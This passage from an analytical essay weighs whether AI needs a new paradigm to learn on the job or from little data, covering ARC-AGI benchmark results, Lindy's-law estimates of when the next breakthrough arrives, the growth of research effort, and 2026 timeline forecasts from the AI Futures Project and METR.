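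Training small models from scratch is a cleaner test because it removes the advantage of pretraining. Vakde's 67-cent transformer solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Ordinary networks can evidently learn more from a narrow set of puzzles than many people thought. But a small network can still train on a huge number of artificial puzzles, and solving grid puzzles doesn't show that a model could learn a language or a trade from as little data as a person does.

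Robotics is short of data because there is no equivalent of the internet for recordings of robot movements. Meta's V-JEPA 2 needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings, after training on more than a million hours of video. This applies pretraining to robotics, which reduces the need for robot data but does not make the system an efficient learner overall.

### When a test and its problem come apart

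A system can score well on a benchmark without solving the problem the benchmark stands for. This can happen when people build the missing ability into the software around the model, often called a harness. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed using three public games. The harness raised the score from 0% to 97.1% in one of the other public games, but in another the score stayed at 0%. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score probably came from the researchers, whose strategy suited that game but not the other.

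Selecting the best attempts can also raise a score without any improvement in play. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had one model play every public game, had a second model replay those on which the first scored below 80, and kept the higher score. Suppose a player is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on a game. One attempt averages 80, but replaying once after every 60 and keeping the better score averages 90. Zeng and colleagues state their rule openly, and their scores are too high for replays to explain entirely, but the headline alone would still mislead a reader.

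Companies also choose which score to announce. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", which is true only of the adapted setup.

The opposite complaint is that critics change the problem whenever AI solves it. Chess once seemed to require intelligence, but after Deep Blue many people decided that it required only calculation. LeCun has moved his examples from objects on tables to robots and cars. After AI systems beat two of its benchmarks in a year, ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth in early 2027, aimed at what it calls the invention gap.

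Changing the problem is sometimes reasonable, because a benchmark is a guess about what an ability requires, and solving it can show that the guess was wrong. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that its series measures whatever gap remains and must therefore keep changing, and that solving this edition would not prove AGI. Saying this in advance is different from deciding that a test never mattered after a system has passed it. It is unfair to keep claiming that current methods can't solve the problem while quietly substituting a different problem. A critic who does this should explain why the earlier prediction failed and whether the new one rests on the same reasoning.

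People can disagree about whether even a clearly written criterion has been met. The foundation said in advance that an AI would beat ARC-AGI-3 if it matched human efficiency on first contact, averaged over all the private games. Astra did so on 55 of the 110 private games. The other 55 are for the offline contest, where the best entry scored 72.56% and the grand prize remains unclaimed. The foundation keeps those games off companies' servers to prevent leaks, so a closed model such as Astra can't easily take the whole test.

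### Rules for a fair test

These cases suggest some rules for testing whether AI has solved a core problem:

- Before testing, write down the ability, the passing score, the deadline and who will judge. Marcus and Brundage's bet does all of this, whereas the AAAI survey question does almost none of it.
- State in advance what a pass would show and what it would leave open.
- Use new items that differ in kind from anything public, and replace them after use. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private.
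- Let the model use its normal memory and tools, but no software designed for the test. If two setups are defensible, publish both scores.
- Give people the same items under the same conditions, including the repeats and variants.
- Count every attempt, so that a lucky success can't hide several failures.
- Judge the method separately, with an ablation of the supposed new ingredient.

To test learning on the job, for example, a company could give a model three months of real work in an unfamiliar business, alongside several new employees. Critics and developers would agree beforehand on how much improvement counts as a pass. Afterwards, an outside judge would compare the model's work on unseen tasks with that of an identical copy that had no access to that experience. If the experienced model improved about as much as the employees, it would have learned on the job. The developers could then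 repeat the comparison with notes alone and with updated weights alone to see which made the difference.

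## Estimates of when another paradigm would arrive

A forecaster who thinks current methods will never learn on the job or from little data has to estimate when someone will invent one that will. In May 2026, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that the wait could be short. The transformer was then nine years old and modern deep learning was sixteen. He gave a 25% chance that another advance as big as the transformer would come within three years, and the same chance that one as big as deep learning would come within five. People who think language models are enough often expect AGI on a similar timescale, so he concluded that needing a new paradigm is no reason to dismiss the risk.

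### Lindy's law

Alexander gets his numbers from Lindy's law, the rule that a process of unknown cause can be expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In another post, he gives the example of a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago. Someone walking past is very unlikely to arrive in the final hour before the next eruption.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned this intuition into a formula in 1993. Suppose that T years have passed since the last change and that the whole interval between changes will turn out to be L years. If we are looking at a random moment in the interval, the fraction T/L is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next change comes within x years if L is no more than T + x, which means that T/L is at least T/(T + x). The chance of that is

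1 − T/(T + x) = x/(T + x)

With T = 9, the chance that another paradigm arrives is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 9/18, or 50%, within nine. With T = 16, the chance reaches 25% after 5.3 years.

In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves objects to this derivation because the random-moment argument works only before we know how much time has passed. Once we know, we need to consider how common intervals of different lengths are and discard those shorter than the time already passed. For example, if every paradigm lasted exactly ten years, a nine-year-old paradigm would certainly end within a year, but the formula gives only a 10% chance.

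A second derivation makes the assumptions clearer. Suppose changes arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ per year, so that the chance of none in the next x years is e^(−λx). If we start by treating all rates as equally likely, T years without a change make the high rates less plausible and leave a probability density of Te^(−λT). Averaging over the possible rates gives

chance of no change = ∫ e^(−λx) × Te^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + x)

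Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, reach the same formula slightly differently, by adding one imaginary past event to the record. They warn that this makes the rule overestimate the chance of an early arrival when little time has passed and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

The formula also has a heavy tail. It gives a 25% chance of a successor to the transformer within three years, but also a 25% chance that it takes more than 27. The 95% range runs from about 12 weeks to 351 years. Because the average wait is infinite, "about as long again" has to mean the median. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, instead defines the law by the average remaining time. That definition is also reasonable, and if the average equals the time already elapsed, it lowers the median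 wait for a successor from nine years to 3.7.

### Which change to count from

The table applies Alexander's formula to different choices of the last comparable change.

| Last comparable change | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
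| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Neural networks, 1950s | about 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |

By the four tests above, the transformer and reasoning models both belong to the deep learning paradigm, so the estimate for a full change of paradigm is the one with a median of 16 years. But which estimate to use depends on how big a change the missing ability requires. LeCun wants to keep deep learning and replace the language model, so the transformer is the natural comparison. For someone who thinks AI must go beyond neural networks, the last row is the relevant one. The two-year median for reasoning models applies only to another advance of that size.

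Using several past changes doesn't remove the problem. Sevilla and Erdil give a formula for this case: if the list contains S changes and the first was T years ago, the chance of another within x years is

1 − (T/(T + x))^S

Four of the changes on Alexander's list have occurred since 2010, which gives a median wait of three years for the next. He also lists the multi-layer perceptron of 1967. Including it adds one event but lengthens the period by 43 years, which raises the median to almost nine years.

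Alexander chose these events because they led to today's language models. The next invention of similar size might improve robots or make training cheaper without supplying the ability that AI lacks. If only half of such inventions supply it, the transformer estimate becomes 25% within six years and 50% within 18. I think this is a bigger weakness in his argument than the choice of starting date, because his figures are for the next large invention, but the people he is answering are waiting for a particular one.

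The formula would also have done badly just before deep learning. A forecaster using it in 2009, counting from 1967, would have given the next change a 2% chance of arriving within a year and a 50% chance of arriving by 2051. A single miss doesn't refute a probabilistic rule, but this rule will always give a low chance of change near the end of a long interval.

Caves concludes that the rule is suitable only when nothing is known about how long the process normally takes. In 1996 Gott applied it to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917. Under the rule, they had a 10% chance of winning by 2005. An estimate that treated them as an ordinary team was 26%, and they won in 2005. One win is only weak evidence that the second estimate was better, but that estimate included relevant information that the first left out. For AI, the relevant information includes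 how many people are looking for new methods and how hard those methods are to find.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) compares the rate of progress in several industries with the number of researchers producing it. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Chip density kept growing by about 35% a year, but by 2014 sustaining that growth took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce of the 1971 size would by then have needed about 36 years to achieve a doubling that took the industry two.

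*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that steady progress takes more and more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Alexander replies that fields usually gain researchers as ideas get harder to find, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. He expects this time to be shorter in AI because its workforce has grown so quickly, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

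We can include both effects by measuring the wait in research effort instead of years. Suppose effort has doubled every two years since 2017 and continues to do so. Then more than half of the effort since the transformer came in the last two years, and the next two years will bring about as much as the whole period since 2017. The table shows the median wait for a successor, first if a unit of effort is as likely to produce one as before, and then if it is one-eighteenth as likely.

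| Research effort | Ideas no harder to find | Ideas 18 times harder to find |
|---|---|---|
| Always constant | 9 years | 162 years |
| Doubles every two years, and continues to | 1.9 years | 8.4 years |
| Doubled every two years until 2026, then constant | 2.8 years | 50 years |

The growth rate is only an illustration, and chips took four decades to become 18 times harder to improve. Still, the table shows that Alexander's "upper bound" depends on growth continuing. If a shortage of money or electricity stopped that growth, the wait could be far longer than nine years.

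Moore's law is also a case of refinement, which should get harder as a technology approaches its limits. A new paradigm can make progress easy again for a while. The study by Bloom and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence that a successor to language models will be hard to find than that language models will become more expensive to improve.

The number of researchers is an equally indirect measure, because most may be working on the current method. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that AI was the fastest-growing category on a large preprint site. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the titles and abstracts in that category have become more alike, mentioning language models much more often and other machine learning terms less. Work on alternatives has therefore probably grown more slowly than the number of researchers.

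### From invention to large-scale use

A new method can also take time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander points out that developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the data centers, so a company willing to bet on a method invented in 2030 could quickly train a very large model with it.

This is plausible for a method that runs on the same chips and learns from the same data. A replacement for the transformer that still predicted text would probably qualify. A method for robots might not, because recordings of robot movements are scarce and data centers can't supply them. Developers would also need time to test whether the method worked at larger scales. A two-year delay would move the 25% point for a successor to the transformer from three years to five, and a five-year delay like the transformer's would move it to eight.

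The delay could also be short because researchers look for methods that suit the computers they have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies may have discovered algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. The companies had little reason to look for methods that needed far more computation than they could buy. If that is right, the next invention will probably work well on the computers available when it arrives.

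Alexander also thinks companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving, but that if progress stalls, they will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have and then continue from where they left off. Jets followed propellers in roughly this way. But this undermines his use of Lindy's law, because if companies search seriously only after a stall, nine years without a successor to the transformer are weak evidence of how long a serious search would take.

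### Whether AI speeds up the search

Alexander expects progress to speed up further once AI systems contribute to the research. They already do at OpenAI. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run them. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company also had much more computing power.

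Most of this is faster execution. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The amount of text understates the importance of planning, though, because one page of instructions can direct weeks of programming. Faster execution can also help people invent, since a researcher with a strange idea no longer needs to persuade a team of engineers to build it. OpenAI's figures don't separate experiments on unusual ideas from routine tuning.

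METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) searched public records up to early August for signs of faster progress. The clearest acceleration was in finding security flaws. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up too. METR also examined seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including the NanoGPT speedrun and the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and none had clearly accelerated.

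Those seven records mostly track refinement and show no sign that AI had sped up even that. METR finds this puzzling given how many improvements people have credited to AI. Companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret, which could explain it. The records also end before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and none of them counts new approaches, which are too rare and too hard to define to graph this way.

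Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to research could make progress accelerate without any further growth in staff or computing power. In their model, the answer depends on three quantities. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they take the return to effort to be 1. Multiplying efficiency by e, about 2.7, adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is the proportional gain in research productivity from each extra point, acceleration sustains itself when

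1 × r × 6.5 > 1

This requires r to be at least 0.15, or 15% per point. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity after models improved by 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they think r is rising. In a METR note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

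The model's measure of efficiency doesn't distinguish refinement from invention, but one extension of it helps. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computation for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, similarly concludes that in research generally, as machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, further gains matter less and the remaining tasks hold back progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as running existing models more efficiently, and less with new network designs. AI could therefore produce a burst of refinement that fades while the search for a new paradigm continues at nearly its old speed.

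*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models can choose good experiments. It tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem for comparison.

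They scored models by how little computation the models needed to match an expert's result. A model that takes 20 hours to match a result that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before that. But the quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

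Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model compare 540 of the submissions with the published literature. It put each one into one of four classes:

- Tuned: an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed: a new combination of existing parts.
- Modified: at least one existing part with a changed structure.
- Invented: at least one part that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 submissions counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. Modified submissions were very rare among older models and became more common with GPT-5.6 Sol and later models. This is good evidence that refinement is getting faster, but it provides no evidence that invention is. The human experts didn't invent anything either. 20% of their submissions were tuned, 72% were composed and 8% were modified. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for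 anyone to develop a new approach, so the test can't show that models are less inventive than people.

AI has so far done worse on longer and less defined projects. Buntz (2026), in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, reports on one such test by researchers from Princeton, Stanford and several other institutions. METR describes a general pattern in which agents beat people on small research budgets and fall behind on large ones. This pattern would arise if agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon run out of them. Running the agents for twice as long then wouldn't produce twice the gain.

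However, a new paradigm may need only one success. If the 540 submissions were independent, finding no inventions among them would still be consistent with a true rate of about one in 180. A company running a hundred thousand experiments could then produce hundreds of inventions, though few if any would be as important as the transformer. Someone would still have to recognize the important one. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two tested models' multipliers fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. New technologies often start worse on the established measure, as small disk drives did, and an agent that keeps only the highest-scoring experiments would discard such an invention.

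## What the evidence implies for timeline forecasts

A forecaster can set a timeline by extending a trend, modeling the inputs to research, or estimating how long a missing invention will take. The best-known forecasts of 2026 mostly do the first two. They rarely give a separate probability that the necessary method doesn't exist yet, so readers must infer what each forecast assumes about paradigms.

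### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. The group's forecasts come mainly from a model of research inputs, such as staff, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

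The group first used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable an automated coder would have to be. But nobody knows what horizon such a coder would need, or whether horizons will grow exponentially or faster. The growth question alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other yardsticks: revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

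uplift after t months = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. A starting uplift of 1.2, the top of the range METR found in an experiment, would delay that date by about a year. A doubling time of 10 months would instead delay it to early 2030.

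The three yardsticks gave similar dates, but the forecasters still disagreed. Kokotajlo's overall forecast for an automated coder had a median of November 2027 and reached 90% by April 2030. Eli Lifland's had a median of January 2030 and didn't reach 90% until October 2070. A forecast with such a long tail leaves time for a missing invention, even if the forecaster doesn't mention one.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the roughly twofold speedup it had found at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

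They now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The table shows the dates their methods gave for this milestone.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
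|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste, or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far AI has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

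The first four methods extend trends, and only the last one models how automation would speed up further research. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks because they rely on overlapping evidence, much of it from Anthropic. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup as low as 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2.

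Outsiders can't easily check the acceleration either, because the case for it depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress.

None of these methods includes a separate probability that an essential invention is missing. That omission is less serious than it seems, because the forecast has AI research being automated before AI matches experts at everything. For the forecast to come true, current methods only have to be good enough to automate AI research, and the automated researchers could then look for whatever is still missing. The forecast therefore depends on whether automated researchers can find new methods as well as refine existing ones.

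### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's February note, replaced the AI Futures model's 33 parameters with 8. His model predicts when AI will automate 99% of AI research and development, using two equations:

yearly growth in S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of algorithms, L is human research labor, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. People work only on tasks AI can't do, so if AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labor. If AI does 99% of them, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much.

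The second equation is an S-curve. E is the level of effective computation, C × S, at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises after that. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective computation to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa thinks 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor could be between about 1,000 and 240 million. He estimates that at the start of 2026, efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold. At those rates, that increase would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years, not counting any speedup from automation.

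Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. He made several assumptions that push this date later, including slower growth in staff and computing power after 2029. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow AI down or three conditions all hold: growth in labor and computing power slows around 2030, nobody makes an architectural breakthrough, and companies find nothing new worth scaling up.

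The model's forecast is therefore conditional on the current paradigm not hitting a wall. Someone who thinks a wall has a 30% chance should apply Kwa's dates only to the other 70%. Their median would be the date when the model's probability of automation reaches 71%, because 0.7 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

Kwa set the parameters from educated guesses and other models, before METR studied Anthropic. In his model, multiplying labor by u multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by u^α. With α at 0.21, near the middle of his plausible range, a 1.7-fold speedup would need about 12 times as much labor. AI would already have to be doing about 92% of research tasks, but Kwa's range for January was 25 to 50%. So either extra labor helps more than his model assumes, or the 1.7 figure is too high.

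### Other revised forecasts

Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. This earliest plausible date doesn't show how likely the experts think it is that superintelligence requires an invention that hasn't been made yet.

Some forecasts had moved before METR's study. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. It also gave AI an even chance of completing some software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed little new thinking. A forecaster can therefore expect enormous time horizons on such tasks and still think that fully automated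 AI research probably won't arrive by the end of 2028.

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Without compounding, doubling the pace of research once would only halve the time remaining. Compounding requires each improvement in AI to speed up the next by enough to overcome the growing difficulty of the research.

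*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. AI still lacks the ability that Patel said was missing in 2025, learning on the job. His forecast is compatible with this if AI can help find a way to provide that ability.

### The case for longer timelines

AI has improved very quickly at coding and mathematics. The best current argument for longer timelines is that being better than top experts at "virtually all tasks" also includes work where results take months to appear and nobody can write a program to check them. No model has yet learned a job over several months as a new employee does, and models still need far more data than people. If learning on the job or learning from as little data as people requires an invention, we can't predict when it will arrive by extending today's curves.

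Automated research might speed up refinement without supplying the invention quickly. None of the 540 research submissions in TasteVal counted as invented.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's final stage would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in training computation and human labor to slow, which would delay that stage further unless AI made up for the slowdown.

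A slowdown in computing growth would hurt AI progress especially if many algorithms work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises this possibility and thinks that shortages of computing power for experiments could still hold back automated research. He considerably shortened his timeline for AI automating AI research, but only moderately changed his view on whether progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power.

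This case explicitly allows for a missing invention, but METR's study weakened it. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and Davidson thinks a twofold speedup already rules out the strongest claims that computing power limits research. However, the evidence comes from one company, and METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

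Recent forecasting records also favor shorter timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This record is a good reason to distrust a forecast of slow progress over the next year. It is weaker evidence about abilities that AI still lacks, since people who underestimated progress in coding could still be right about those abilities.

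The case for long timelines is therefore more convincing for the last few abilities than for automated coding. It would be much weaker if a model learned an unfamiliar job over several months, or if AI agents invented a method that worked at large scale.

### How much each kind of evidence matters

Evidence can change a timeline forecast by making it more or less likely that current methods are enough, or by changing how quickly those methods seem to be progressing. The table combines both effects.

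| Evidence | Effect on a timeline | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm theory | Neither shorter nor longer | Weak | Explains regular progress within a paradigm but gives no date for its end |
| Past technologies | Shorter than a forecast of an imminent plateau, but with a wider range | Moderate | Falling costs usually kept falling, while the airspeed record stopped for 50 years |
| Patents | Almost none | Very weak | The data are old and compatible with either view |
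| Training experiments | Longer if computing growth slows | Moderate | Much of the measured gain in efficiency came from ideas that help more at larger scale |
| Pretraining loss | Slightly shorter | Weak to moderate | The fall sped up in 2026, but a backlog may explain it and loss doesn't translate directly into abilities |
| Benchmark curves | Shorter | Strong for coding and mathematics, weaker elsewhere | Time horizons have outrun their earlier trend, mainly on tasks that a program can check |
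| Named problems | Shorter for AI research, longer for work that requires learning on the job | Strong | AI solved several without leaving deep learning, but others remain |

The most direct evidence about whether current methods are enough comes from problems that critics said would require a new method. When AI solves one of these problems with current methods, the critics' other predictions become less credible, especially if they gave the same reason for them. Those predictions become more credible if the problem remains unsolved, especially after developers have worked hard on it for years.

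Patent evidence should barely change a forecast for the next few years, partly because it is old. The data in the main study of AI patents end in 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Someone forecasting 2029 can use benchmark results and company data that are only weeks old.

Even if AI patents really have become less disruptive, it is also unclear whether this implies shorter or longer timelines. Inventors may have found a method with plenty of room for improvement, which would suggest a shorter timeline, or they may be making ever smaller improvements to a method that is nearly exhausted. The disruption index can't distinguish these cases.

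Old patents are more useful for forecasting sales of AI products, because a company may take years to build a product around an existing model.

### An illustrative mixture

A forecaster who isn't sure whether current methods are enough can estimate the chance of success in each case and take a weighted average. If p is the probability that they are enough, then

total = p × 60% + (1 − p) × 12.5%

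The 60% is an illustrative chance that AI matches top experts by the end of 2029 if current methods are enough. The 12.5% is the chance if they are not. It is the Lindy estimate of a 25% chance that a successor to the transformer arrives within three years, multiplied by an assumed 50% chance that this successor supplies the missing ability and developers also scale it up in time.

The total is 22% when p is 0.2, 36% when p is 0.5, and 55% when p is 0.9. Two people who agree on everything except whether language models are enough could therefore give forecasts 33 percentage points apart. The next table changes the second figure and keeps the 60%.

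| Chance of success if a new method is needed | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 30% | 54% | 42 points |
| 12.5% | 22% | 36% | 55% | 33 points |
| 30% | 36% | 45% | 57% | 21 points |
| 50% | 52% | 55% | 59% | 7 points |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Whether a capability requires a new paradigm doesn't affect a timeline forecast if the missing invention would cause no delay, and it has little effect if the delay would be short. Suppose the chance of reaching the capability by a given date is 60% if current methods suffice. If the chance is still 50% when an invention is missing, raising the probability that current methods suffice by ten points adds only one point to the overall forecast. If the chance falls to 12.5%, the same change adds almost five points.

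Growth in research effort could raise the second figure. If effort keeps doubling every two years and ideas get no harder to find, the formula used earlier gives a 66% chance of a successor within three years instead of 25%. Halving this as before gives 33%, close to the middle row. The bottom rows would require AI to speed up the search even more, or developers to find and scale up the right method almost every time.

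The same calculation shows how much a single piece of evidence can matter. Suppose a forecaster starts with p at 0.5 and learns that AI has solved a problem that critics named in advance. If this result was three times as likely in a world where current methods are enough as in one where they are not, p rises to 0.75 and the total from 36% to 48%. A patent result only 1.1 times as likely would raise p to 0.52 and the total to 37%.

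A forecast depends more on p when the deadline is short. The Lindy formula gives only about a 10% chance of a successor to the transformer within a year, or 5% after the same halving. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range implies a 50% chance that AI beats top experts before 2028. To reach that 50%, a forecaster who accepted the 5% figure would need p to be at least 0.47, assuming that current methods, if they are enough, are certain to succeed by then. If they had only a 70% chance of succeeding by then, p would have to be at least 0.69. Forecasters with a lower p can reach 50% only if they expect automated researchers to supply the missing invention within months.

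These totals assume, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts do, that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If a slowdown has a 20% chance and would rule out success by the deadline, a 50% forecast becomes 40%. Companies have begun to restrict how they train their models. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records, for example, that OpenAI stopped training its leading models on the live internet because of "significant risks". This falls short of a pause, but a forecast of what will happen, not only of what is technically possible, has to allow for further restrictions.

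### Whether a trend can survive a change of paradigm

Astral Codex Ten argues that extending the trend in language models is the best way to forecast AI, even if language models never become AGI. One reason is that a new paradigm may arrive soon enough to cause little delay. The other is that it will most likely start where language models stop working and then progress at the same rate. In the past, new paradigms proved useful when an old one could no longer efficiently turn extra scale into better results.

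The airspeed record up to the 1960s fits this description, since jets took over before the limits of propeller planes could flatten the overall trend. The trend in AI capability scores also held up fairly well for a year after reasoning models arrived. This is a weaker example because reasoning models use the same network design and developers didn't have to wait for the old method to fail.

This argument assumes that a replacement always arrives in time. For the airspeed record, none has arrived since 1976. People also tend to study trends that didn't stop early, which makes replacements look more reliable than they are.

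The replacement might not start at the same level or improve at the same rate, either. Small disk drives began with far less capacity than the drives they later displaced. A new kind of AI might likewise learn efficiently but have much less knowledge than a language model, so developers would have to wait for it to catch up or find a way to combine the two. Progress could also speed up, as it did for superconductors, whose record temperature rose about 14 times as fast after researchers discovered a new compound in 1987.

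A forecaster can keep the trend and allow for a possible gap. Suppose the trend reaches the target at the end of 2028, but there is a 50% chance that language models stall first. Suppose any delay follows the nine-year Lindy formula and progress then resumes where it stopped. The chance of reaching the target is then 50% by the end of 2028, 62.5% by the end of 2031, 75% by the end of 2037 and 90% by the end of 2064. Extending the trend alone gives the right median in this example but misses the long tail, which resembles the one in Lifland's August forecast.
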